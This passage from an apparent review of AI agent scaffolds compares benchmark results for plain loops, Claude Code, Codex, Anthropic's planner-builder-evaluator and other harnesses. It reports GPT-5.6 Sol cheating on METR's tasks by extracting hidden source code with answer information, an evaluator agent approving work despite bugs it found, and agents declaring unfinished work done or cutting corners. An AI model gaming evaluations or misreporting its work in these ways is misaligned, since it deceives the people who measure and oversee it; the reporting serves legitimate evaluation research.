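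|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower | almost −10 |

All these scores predate the grading corrections. Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but far higher in Claude Code. A test with CORE-Agent alone would have suggested that the newer model was worse at long technical tasks.

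### A hundredfold difference in cost

Gundlach and colleagues used the leaderboard's data, which by then covered 18 models, to compare the cost and accuracy of scaffolds. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the accuracy of the general-purpose one for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in those cases would lower the price as much as roughly two years of progress.

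On GAIA, where Auto-GPT had done badly, the specialist scaffold made some models more accurate and others less accurate. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, the specialist scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. That scaffold has the model run its program and use any errors to fix it. The gain may have been so consistent because this feedback gives a model new information whatever its strengths.

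Gundlach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the scores. After accounting for cost and benchmark, they found that the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than the language model did. But this result depends on which models and scaffolds are in the data. Vals AI tested a much wider range of models in a single scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and the models' scores differed by almost 90 points.

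The baseline was a general-purpose scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code, so a model that is bad at this may gain from almost any alternative. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks and so do less well on other tasks. Their data can't separate the effects of tools, memory, prompts and repeated attempts. The results therefore show that scaffolds can make a large difference, but not that they can replace a model's planning.

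### Training a model inside its scaffold

A developer that sells both a model and a scaffold can train the model to work in that scaffold. The model might then learn when to use each tool and how to respond to each kind of error message. If so, its score in the scaffold would partly reflect that training, and another model would gain less from the same scaffold.

The CORE-Bench team suggests this as one explanation for its results, since Claude Code helped both Claude 4.5 models more than it helped the earlier ones. Its other suggestion is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Running Opus 4.5 in a plain loop would help decide between them, because the model should also do well there if the instructions were the problem. Neither explanation easily accounts for the opposite results of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, which both came before the 4.5 models.

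Vibe Kanban's *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps* describes an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent worked best after its developers removed their own tools and left only two, which they say Anthropic had fine-tuned. This is a company's account of its own product, and having fewer tools to choose from may have helped by itself.

Gundlach and colleagues think it plausible that Anthropic improves its models and Claude Code together, but they say they can't demonstrate it with their data. Vals AI's results are evidence against this, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored higher in mini-SWE-agent than in their own developers' products. Training in a scaffold may still make a model faster or cheaper to run in that scaffold, or teach it skills that carry over to a plain loop. None of these comparisons measured the effect properly, which would require a developer to train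 two copies of a model, only one of them in the scaffold, and test both in several scaffolds.

Training inside a scaffold does not necessarily teach a model to plan. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes reasoning models trained for software repair with a simplified version of Agentless. The scaffold set the order of the steps, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for the repair. The model could therefore get better at writing fixes without having to decide what to do next.

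## METR's tests of simple loops against Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most time horizons with two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. It has tested several times whether commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex do better, and has found no clear advantage. Sceptics had argued that they would, because their developers have put so much work into them. Unlike a plain loop, Claude Code and Codex have models keep to-do lists on long tasks, so these tests also indicate whether such aids help a strong model.

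### GPT-4's training against METR's scaffolds

METR wanted to estimate how much more capable a model might become after a safety test. In *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024), it compared GPT-4's gains from OpenAI's further training, done after the model had learned to predict text, with the gains from METR's own work on the scaffold.

The agents attempted 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering difficult science questions. In the simplest scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python, the base model succeeded on 5% of tasks (±2 points). The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% (±6).

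METR then kept the June version of GPT-4 and improved the scaffold, adopting OpenAI's format for tool requests and adding tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images. In the final scaffold, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of GPT-4, fine-tuned by METR on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. These changes raised the success rate to 38% (±6). The eight-point gain was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the roughly 25 points that OpenAI's training had added.

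Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's fullest scaffold made about as much difference as OpenAI's training. GPT-3.5 Turbo must therefore have scored around 12% in that scaffold, well below GPT-4 in the simplest one. METR also ran an August 2023 version of Auto-GPT and LangChain's version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, which suggested that a small change to the prompt or loop could easily make an agent worse by accident.

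The study doesn't show how far a scaffold can help a model that lacks such training. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and ran it only in the simplest scaffold. About 60% of the score came from questions and reasoning puzzles, which usually need less planning than a long project. METR expected that further work on scaffolds and fine-tuning would produce larger gains.

### ReAct, Triframe, Codex and Claude Code

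In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5.

METR's ReAct scaffold is a plain loop. In Triframe, before each action, one model call suggests a strategy, several others propose actions in parallel, and several more compare the proposals. The software then carries out only the highest-rated action.

Codex is close to ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent also runs in a simple loop, but it can start subagents, which are separate model runs that search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, and each developer has optimised its product for its own models.

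Only the Opus 4.5 test compared a plain loop with a more elaborate scaffold. In the GPT-5 test, METR's scaffold, Triframe, was the elaborate one because it adds advice and a choice of actions at every step.

METR ran the agents on its time-horizon tasks with a budget per attempt of 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, regardless of scaffold. It also looked for technical faults in tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffold. In some cases the scoring code had rejected a correct answer because of an extra space or line break, and METR corrected those scores.

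### A tie in resampled data

METR used bootstrap samples to judge whether a difference could be due to the choice of tasks. A bootstrap sample is a data set of the same size as the real one, made by drawing from the real one at random and allowing repeats. With five tasks, A to E, one sample might contain A, A, C, E and E. METR recalculated the time horizons for each sample and counted how often each scaffold had the longer time horizon.

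| Model | Scaffold | Help with planning | Ahead in bootstrap samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | ReAct | None | 49.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | To-do list, subagents on request | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Advice and rated proposals before every action | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | To-do list | 14.5% |

With Opus 4.5, each scaffold won about half of the samples. Triframe beat Codex in most samples, but not in the roughly 97.5% usually required for statistical significance. These percentages show how often one scaffold came out ahead, not its success rate or the size of the difference. A result near 50% means that the two estimates were almost equal, but there could still be a real difference that the test had too few tasks to detect.

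Claude Code might also have needed more tokens than ReAct. METR checked this by plotting each agent's time horizon at smaller budgets, counting every unfinished run as a failure. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed.

### Sticking to a four-step plan

In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan to find a solution and worked through it. It recognised only at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, but submitted it anyway instead of going back to try another approach. METR suggests that the model may have a strong drive to tick items off a list and an aversion to unticking them.

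If that is right, the task list did harm by keeping the model on a bad plan. The model had already noticed the problem, so a verifier that only reported a poor result would have added no information. A scaffold would have needed a rule for what to do next, such as reconsidering the plan while tokens remained.

This was one run, and METR did not test Claude Code without the list. Opus 4.5 might have submitted the same solution in ReAct. But the example shows how a model can follow a plan coherently and still plan badly, because planning includes deciding when to abandon the plan.

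In a task with a limited number of queries to an unknown function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code also used up most of its queries several times by running an automated script that didn't print the results. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, even though there was no user.

### Limits of METR's comparison

METR's agents worked alone, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check the work in progress. A user could have told Opus 4.5 to discard its four-step plan. The test therefore measures how well these products support unattended work, and may understate their value to a programmer who is present.

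METR also describes its adaptations of the two products as rough. It thinks small changes, such as a prompt that discourages the model from giving up early, could make the agents moderately better. METR's own scaffolds also had an advantage. METR says it has not optimised them for any one model family, but it normally uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model and fix faults. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the scaffold that seemed to suit its model better.

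GPT-5 was also not the model best matched to Codex. METR thought it plausible that GPT-5-Codex would use Codex much better, though it doubted that the time horizon would more than double. An earlier result makes it less likely that the test missed a large gain from Codex. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold and at less than an hour in Codex. A simple scaffold with compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's own. The task sets were not identical, and METR had spent much less time refining the compaction scaffold.

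These estimates are very uncertain. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's scaffold, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A forum post from April 2026, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, attributes this to a shortage of long tasks. Of METR's 228 tasks, 82 take a person less than four minutes, and a 98% success rate on those gives almost no information about a time horizon of several hours. METR replies that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every agent in a similar way. Comparisons between agents are therefore more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Even so, METR could still have missed a modest benefit from Claude Code.

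### Why Claude Code gained so much elsewhere

Opus 4.5 is also the model that gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when it moved from CORE-Agent to Claude Code. That gain is compatible with METR's tie if CORE-Agent was lowering the model's score, since Claude Code could then do much better than CORE-Agent without beating a sound simple loop. The tie makes this explanation more plausible, and Auto-GPT's poor results in the 2024 study are a similar case. A bad scaffold can apparently lower a model's score far more than a good one raises it above what a decent loop achieves.

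METR's tasks are also self-contained and precisely specified, so tools for exploring a large, unfamiliar project help less. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond fixing reported issues, found notable improvements when models from OpenAI and Anthropic ran in Codex and Claude Code instead of mini-SWE-agent. In those products, the models also explored, searched and ran code about 1.5 to 2 times as much. They may have done better because they were more thorough, rather than because they chose better steps.

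An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Opus 4.8 on 80 private programming tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and in deepagents, which works with models from several developers. Opus succeeded on 48.8% of tasks with Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% with deepagents. Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points behind on the 61 tasks from real software projects but almost 24 points ahead on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's scaffold and deepagents differed by about one point overall. Each run was limited to 20 minutes, which makes the study a weak test of long-horizon coherence.

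Commenters on the April forum post said that scaffolds make a large difference on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) found a smaller difference on 50 tasks from a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench Pro. With the model held fixed, success rates in three open-source scaffolds differed by at most eight percentage points, or four tasks. But tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of forty. Each scaffold also had its own typical way of failing, which was largely the same for both models tested. One tended to idle until time ran out, while another tended to run out of turns.

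### Comparisons with newer models

METR's February test could not rule out a modest difference, but a later study by researchers at Shandong University set a limit on its size. Dickson (2026) reports in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* that the researchers ran five models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on nearly 500 software tasks. The most elaborate and the most minimal scaffold were statistically equivalent to within five percentage points, although the third did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same set-up. A difference between single runs of two scaffolds could therefore easily be due to chance.

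Claude Code's advantage on long tasks may lie in efficiency. *LoLBench* (2026) tests agents on long-horizon changes to large software systems. With Opus 5, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent each completed 14 tasks, but mini-SWE-agent took 3.2 times as long, generated five times as many tokens and cost 2.8 times as much. Claude Code made the model more efficient on these tasks but did not extend what it could do.

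METR expected to repeat its comparison as new models appeared, but cheating has made such measurements harder to interpret. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

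According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The scaffold can influence how often a model cheats, so a longer time horizon in one scaffold might reflect more undetected cheating instead of better planning. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

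## Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator for multi-hour projects

METR tested Claude Code and Codex on self-contained tasks. Anthropic has built scaffolds for larger projects that can take an agent hours, such as writing a complete web application from a one-sentence request. Its engineers added parts to compensate for specific weaknesses in late-2025 models, then removed some when newer models no longer needed them. Their evidence is a handful of runs they judged themselves, but two similar scaffolds from other groups, LongHorizon-Harness and OneDayAgent, have benchmark results.

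### A task list and written handovers

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reported that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, could not build a good web application from a prompt such as "build a clone of claude.ai". The agent tended to try to do everything at once and run out of context with a feature half finished. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spend time getting the program to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the program already existed and declare the job done.

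To address this, Anthropic used a special prompt in the first session to have the model expand the user's request into a file of requirements. For the claude.ai clone, the file listed more than 200 features, each marked as failing. The entry for the "New Chat" button, for example, included steps for clicking it and checking that a new conversation appeared in the sidebar. The model also wrote a progress log and a script that started the program, and saved a first version of the code in Git, a version-control system.

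Every later session followed a fixed routine, which two Anthropic employees, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), describe in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. The agent reads the log, starts the program and checks that it still works. It picks one failing feature, builds it and tests it in a browser. If the test succeeds, the agent saves the code and marks the feature as passing. The scaffold then resets the context, and a fresh session continues from the files.

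As in Codex, the model wrote the list itself, but people had decided that it should plan before building and finish one feature at a time. Those rules replaced some of the model's judgement about how to divide the work. The list also gave each new session a definition of "done" that didn't depend on how complete the program looked.

### Rushing near the context limit

Resets were also meant to counter "context anxiety", the engineers' term for some models' tendency to wrap up their work when, by their own estimate, they were close to the limit of their context window. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or left tasks unfinished even with plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

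Cognition fixed this by switching on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, which suggests that it had been rushing because of its estimate of the remaining space, not because of the amount of text in the window. The fix gave the model no help with planning, even though the skipped steps could have looked like poor planning.

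Compaction did not stop Sonnet 4.5 from rushing to finish as its context window filled. Anthropic explains that the agent never starts fresh, so the anxiety can persist. A reset removes the reason to rush by starting a new session with an almost empty window, but the written handover has to contain everything that session needs. Resets also made runs slower and more complicated, and used more tokens.

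Both methods can lose information. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it's hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. The service it describes therefore keeps a full log of the run outside the context window, and the agent can reread parts of it.

### From one sentence to a tested program

In March 2026, Anthropic described a new scaffold with three agents, each a separate run of Claude with its own prompt. The first version used Opus 4.5.

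The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Its prompt encourages an ambitious scope with minimal technical detail, because a wrong decision at this stage would spread through all later work. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the November scaffold had this fault because its list of hundreds of features could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

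The builder then works through the specification in sprints, one feature at a time. Before each sprint, it writes down what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews this proposal and can flag weak tests or missing cases. The two exchange files until they agree on a contract, and the builder writes code only after that.

At the end of the sprint, the builder reviews its own work and hands it to the evaluator. The evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would, using Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser. It scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below a fixed minimum, the sprint fails and the builder receives a detailed account of the faults.

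Unlike the self-critique prompts of 2023, this evaluator can observe what the program does, but it still needed a lot of human help. In early runs it found real bugs, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer who built the scaffold read the evaluator's logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from his own, and rewrote its prompt. The evaluator's verdicts therefore relied partly on his judgement, which he had written into the prompt.

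Prabaker and Wilson add that the team tried giving the evaluator the full record of the builder's work but preferred a short handover. An evaluator that reads the builder's reasoning can adopt the builder's mistaken confidence.

An earlier experiment with website design shows that the written criteria also helped without any feedback. The builder and the evaluator received the same four criteria, which penalised generic designs. Over 5 to 15 rounds, the evaluator's scores generally rose and then levelled off, although the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. The first drafts, written before any criticism, were already noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. As with Self-Refine's missing instruction, some of the apparent benefit of criticism came from telling the model what to aim for.

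### A game maker with and without the scaffold

Anthropic compared the scaffold with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The program had to include a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images of characters and objects), behaviours for the characters, and a mode for playing the games. Both runs used Opus 4.5.

The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but the game did not work. Characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to keyboard input, because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game.

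In the other run, the planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints. It added animation, sound, shareable links and an AI assistant for designing levels. The contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria, all for the level editor. The evaluator found specific faults, including a logic error that affected the delete key. In the finished program, the engineer could move a character and play the game. But the character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and one wall was too high to jump.

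Prabaker and Wilson say this run took about six hours and cost about $200. That was more than 20 times the cost of the single agent's run, which must therefore have cost less than $10. The comparison doesn't show what a single agent could have done with the same budget, for instance if the software had prompted it to play the game and keep fixing faults, or had picked the best of 20 attempts. The decisive difference was a working play mode, which more likely came from an evaluator that tries to play the game than from a longer specification.

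### Parts that newer models made unnecessary

Anthropic removed the resets first. When it ran its earlier scaffold with Opus 4.5, the model no longer wrapped up its work prematurely, and the resets had become ["dead weight"](Anthropic).

The March scaffold therefore ran each agent as one continuous session and relied on compaction. Prabaker and Wilson's talk dates the change to Opus 4.6, but both of Anthropic's written accounts date it to Opus 4.5.

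The engineer then tried to simplify the rest. A drastic cut made the results worse without revealing which parts had mattered, so he began removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and with it he dropped the sprints. The builder worked coherently for more than two hours without the job being divided into sprints. He also moved the evaluator from the end of every sprint to the end of the build. The builder could then fix the faults it found and submit again.

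Anthropic kept the planner because, without it, the builder started work immediately and produced a program with fewer features. This is only limited help with planning. Anthropic had prompted the planner to be ambitious, so a longer list of features doesn't show that it chose or ordered the steps better than the builder would have.

The evaluator's value depended on the task. With Opus 4.5, the projects were close to the limit of what the builder could do alone, and the evaluator caught significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of this work reliably, and the evaluator only added cost on those parts, but it still helped with the harder ones.

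Anthropic tested the simplified scaffold with a request for a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124. In the first round, the evaluator praised the design but found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the second round, it found that the record button didn't capture sound and that users couldn't split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge. The builder had put features like these in the program without making them work, much as the single agent had with its game.

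The finished program could produce a short song, but the music was poor. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could confirm that the controls worked but could give little feedback on how the music sounded.

These runs are weak evidence about how much each part of the scaffold contributes. Anthropic published one run of each program, and the engineer who designed the scaffold judged the results without a fixed scoring system. The model changed while he was removing parts, and there was no single-agent run of the music program for comparison. Because the two programs were different, the lower cost doesn't show that the simpler scaffold was more efficient. Wilson thinks the full pattern is suited mainly to new projects, unless a team adapts it to its existing code and tests it there.

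Later models may need even less help. In Anthropic's July 2026 customer story *Working at the frontier*, Cognition's head of research calls Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight.

### A manager and an auditor around Claude Code

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar division of labour on benchmarks. The scaffold, developed at Alibaba, wraps three roles around an existing agent such as Claude Code and repeats the following round up to 25 times.

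A manager keeps a record of the requirements, the files produced so far and the facts established. It has no access to the computer and relies entirely on this record and earlier audit reports. It writes one subtask with success criteria. An executor, a fresh Claude Code session, works on the subtask for up to 30 minutes. An auditor then inspects the result. It can view files and screens but not change them, and it sees only a summary of what the executor did. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it.

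Unlike Anthropic's planner, the manager chooses the next step after every round. The scaffold also resets the context every time, which Anthropic had stopped doing.

| Benchmark | Model | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold | Tokens used, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 0.76 times |
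| OSWorld 2.0, 108 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times (output only) |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | |

WeaveBench gives the clearest comparison because Qwen ran in Claude Code both with and without the extra roles. Its tasks combine desktop programs with the command line, and a task passes if Opus 4.7, the judge, scores it at least 0.8 out of 1. Qwen passed about 59 tasks in Claude Code alone and 92 with the full scaffold. The average score rose less steeply, from 0.70 to 0.84, so some of the newly passed tasks had probably been close to the threshold already.

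The OSWorld results are harder to interpret because the baseline agents could only use the screen, whereas LongHorizon-Harness could also use the command line. Better tools may therefore explain much of the gain. The tests were office tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. With Opus 4.7, LongHorizon-Harness completed 12 of the 34 tasks, compared with 7 for the baseline. It completed eight that the baseline had not, but failed three that the baseline had completed.

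On WeaveBench, some gains clearly came from better coherence. In one task, Qwen had to analyse a video connection with Wireshark, a network tool. With Claude Code alone, it recognised that a dialog box was not responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the scaffold, the record listed the failed attempt and the evidence still missing, and later sessions collected that evidence. In another task, the auditor noticed that a screenshot showed the wrong view despite its correct file name, and the manager assigned a new subtask to replace it.

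Ma and colleagues ran both models on WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, which makes it possible to calculate the share of the gap closed.

| Model | Score in Claude Code | Score with LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens per task in Claude Code | Tokens per task with LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 0.524 | 0.733 | 10.7 million | 34.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.680 | 0.809 | 16.5 million | 11.1 million |

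The scaffold improved Qwen's score by 134% of its original gap to Opus, so Qwen with the scaffold beat Opus without it. The scaffold also improved Opus's score. When both models used it, Opus led by 0.08, which was about half its original lead.

Almost all of Qwen's gain came from six tasks on which it had scored 0.04 or less in Claude Code. On the other eleven, its average score rose by only about 0.01. The scaffold used about seven times as many tokens on the six tasks as Claude Code alone. It may have succeeded on them by planning better, or by retrying after failed attempts. An agent without a manager could also retry if a verifier kept sending it back to work.

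Ma and colleagues did not run an ablation that removed the manager or the auditor, so their results can't separate these explanations. The token counts show only how much each agent was used. The manager used 2% to 8% of the tokens and the auditor 19% to 38%, depending on the benchmark, and the executor used the rest. Ma and colleagues suggest that Opus used fewer tokens with the scaffold because it needed fewer rounds of repair. Fresh sessions may also have reduced token use by keeping the prompts shorter.

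On Terminal-Bench, the scaffold helped most with system administration, where Qwen's success rate rose from 59% to 89% over 27 runs. An auditor can easily check whether a program is installed or a service is running. Success fell from 79% to 67% in data science and from 92% to 75% in mathematics, but these drops amount to only three runs and two runs. Ma and colleagues note that an auditor can't supply an ability the model lacks, and that the scaffold can mark a wrong answer as verified if the manager misinterprets the task.

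### OneDayAgent's ablation

In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) did test planning and checking separately. OneDayAgent divides a request into at most six subtasks, carries them out in turn, checks the final product against the original request, and repairs any part that fails the check. The benchmark has 104 everyday tasks, such as revising a slide deck with information from the web. All four versions below used the model GLM-5.2. They also kept the same memory system, because the agent could not finish tasks without it.

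| Version | Score (0 to 1) | Minutes per task | Tasks that scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.771 | 27.6 | 9 |
| Division into subtasks | 0.804 | 38.1 | 3 |
| Final check and repair | 0.804 | 29.7 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 5 |

Checking and dividing up the work each added about 3.3 points alone and 5.0 together, so they probably prevented some of the same failures. Checking took about two extra minutes per task, while dividing up the work took more than ten. This fits Anthropic's experience that a single check at the end can still be worthwhile after the sprints are removed.

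But these differences may be largely chance. In the version with only a final check, the number of tasks that scored zero fell by seven, though about four of the 104 tasks went to repair. Because a check can improve the product only through a repair, at least three of those improvements must have come from ordinary variation between runs. The full version also scored lower on 12 tasks than the version with neither part.

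The final check triggered repairs on 56.7% of tasks with Qwen3.6-27B, a weaker model, compared with 8.6% with GLM-5.2 in the full version. Qwen3.6-27B still scored only 0.613. Zheng and colleagues ran the ablation only with GLM-5.2, the strongest of their five models, so it's unclear whether the weaker ones gained more from the scaffold.

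## Planning components switched on and off in models of different strength

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of varying strength with and without a planning component. The models were Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B and three Nvidia Nemotron-3 models with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. A written plan nearly doubled the smallest model's success rate at fixing bugs. It made the two strongest models cheaper to run but no better at the task.

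### A plan that returns every turn

Fan and colleagues built their own coding scaffold around a ReAct loop. In the version with planning, the software instructs the model to start any job of about three or more steps by writing a task list. The model must keep exactly one task marked as in progress and mark each finished task as completed. Before every turn, the software adds the current list to the prompt as a reminder, so the list stays in context as the run gets longer. For the version without planning, Fan and colleagues removed the instructions, the reminders and the tool for updating the list.

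As in Codex, the model writes the list itself. The version without the list still provided some human guidance through standing instructions to explore the files, read before editing, test changes and summarise the result. The experiment therefore measures what a persistent list adds for a model that already has a rough order of work.

Each model made one attempt at the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a limit of 300 steps per task.

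| Benchmark | Model | Success without the plan | Success with the plan | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |
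| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 30B | 9.0% | 13.5% | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 28.1% | $0.38 | $0.28 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 550B | 46.1% | 44.9% | $2.52 | $2.43 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 39.3% | 37.1% | $3.71 | $2.22 |

The only statistically significant difference in success was the 30B model's gain on SWE-bench, from 68 solved problems to 126. Its four-task gain on Terminal-Bench and the larger models' small drops could be due to chance. The savings were substantial for Mistral on both benchmarks and for the 550B model on SWE-bench, but less than 4% for the 550B model on Terminal-Bench.

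### Where the runs stopped

To find out why the plan helped, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn by its purpose, such as finding the relevant code, fixing it or verifying the fix. Its labels agreed with human annotators' about 94% of the time.

Without the plan, the 30B model's median SWE-bench run lasted five turns. In 68.6% of runs it never edited the code, and in most of these it only searched for the relevant part of the project. With the plan, the median run lasted 40 turns, and the share of runs without an edit fell to 27.8%.

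The two strongest models almost always made an edit, with or without the plan, but then kept checking their work for too long. The plan shortened the 550B model's median run from 108 turns to 74 and Mistral's from 68 to 53, mostly by reducing this repeated checking. The same kind of list corrected the opposite fault in the small model, which had been stopping too early.

The 120B model doesn't fit this pattern. On SWE-bench, its share of runs without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4% with the plan. On Terminal-Bench, the 30B model stopped before writing any code in only 10.7% of runs without the plan and 8.3% with it, so less early stopping can explain little of its four-task gain there.

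### Better planning or more persistence?

Fan and colleagues' tables imply that, without the plan, the 30B model edited code in about 31% of its SWE-bench runs and solved the problem in 43% of those. With the plan, it edited code in 72% of runs but solved the problem in 35% of those. If the plan had helped the model make better decisions, one might expect the success rate among runs that reached an edit to have risen.

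The comparison isn't quite fair, because the few runs that reached an edit without the plan were probably on easier problems. But the results are what we would expect if the plan only helped the agent persist. The plan led to about 200 more runs with an edit and 58 more solved problems, so fewer than three in ten of the additional edits led to a solved problem.

Persistence and planning also overlap. A list whose next item is "fix the function" may keep a model going because it shows that finding the function was only the first step. An experiment could separate the two by dropping the list and having the software send a plain instruction to continue whenever the model stops without making an edit. Fan and colleagues did not test this, nor did they have a control like the shuffled text in Zhang and colleagues' customer-service experiment.

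Another of their ablations shows how much the 30B model depended on keeping runs from ending early. When they kept the plan but removed the special tools for files and searches, leaving only a command line, its SWE-bench score fell from 25.2% to 10.2%, a larger drop than removing the plan caused. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of these runs ended after the model tried to use tools that had been removed. The 550B model did better with only a command line, solving 69.4% of the SWE-bench problems at less than half the cost.

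Help with memory, by contrast, benefited the 550B model more than the 30B model. With a context window of 32,000 tokens and no method for shortening the record, the 550B model solved only 6.4% of the SWE-bench problems, because most runs outgrew the window. Four methods of deleting or summarising old material raised this to between 51% and 58%. The 30B model rose from 9.4% to between 21% and 24%. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the average gain across the four models shrank from 35.7 points to 2.7. A strong model can therefore need a scaffold for long-horizon coherence even when it gains nothing from a task list.

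### About a third of the gap

Without plans, the 120B model led the 30B model by 33.0 points on SWE-bench. The plan added 11.6 points to the 30B model's score, closing about 35% of the gap. On Terminal-Bench, it closed 4.5 of 19.1 points, or about 24%. Fan and colleagues do not report these shares, which are calculated from their tables, and the Terminal-Bench share depends on a gain of four tasks.

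These results don't show that planning accounted for a third of the difference between the models. The larger model may also know more about programming, use tools more reliably and recognise a bad fix more often. That third also includes any gain from persistence. Even with the plan, 56% of the 30B model's failures began with not finding the right file. The 550B model usually found the right place and then wrote a faulty fix.

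The larger gap to the 550B model was 54.2 points on SWE-bench, and the plan closed about 21% of it. The small model looks somewhat better when cost is considered. With the plan, it cost about a third as much per SWE-bench problem as the 120B model without one, and solved a little over half as many.

### Human-written plans and short tasks

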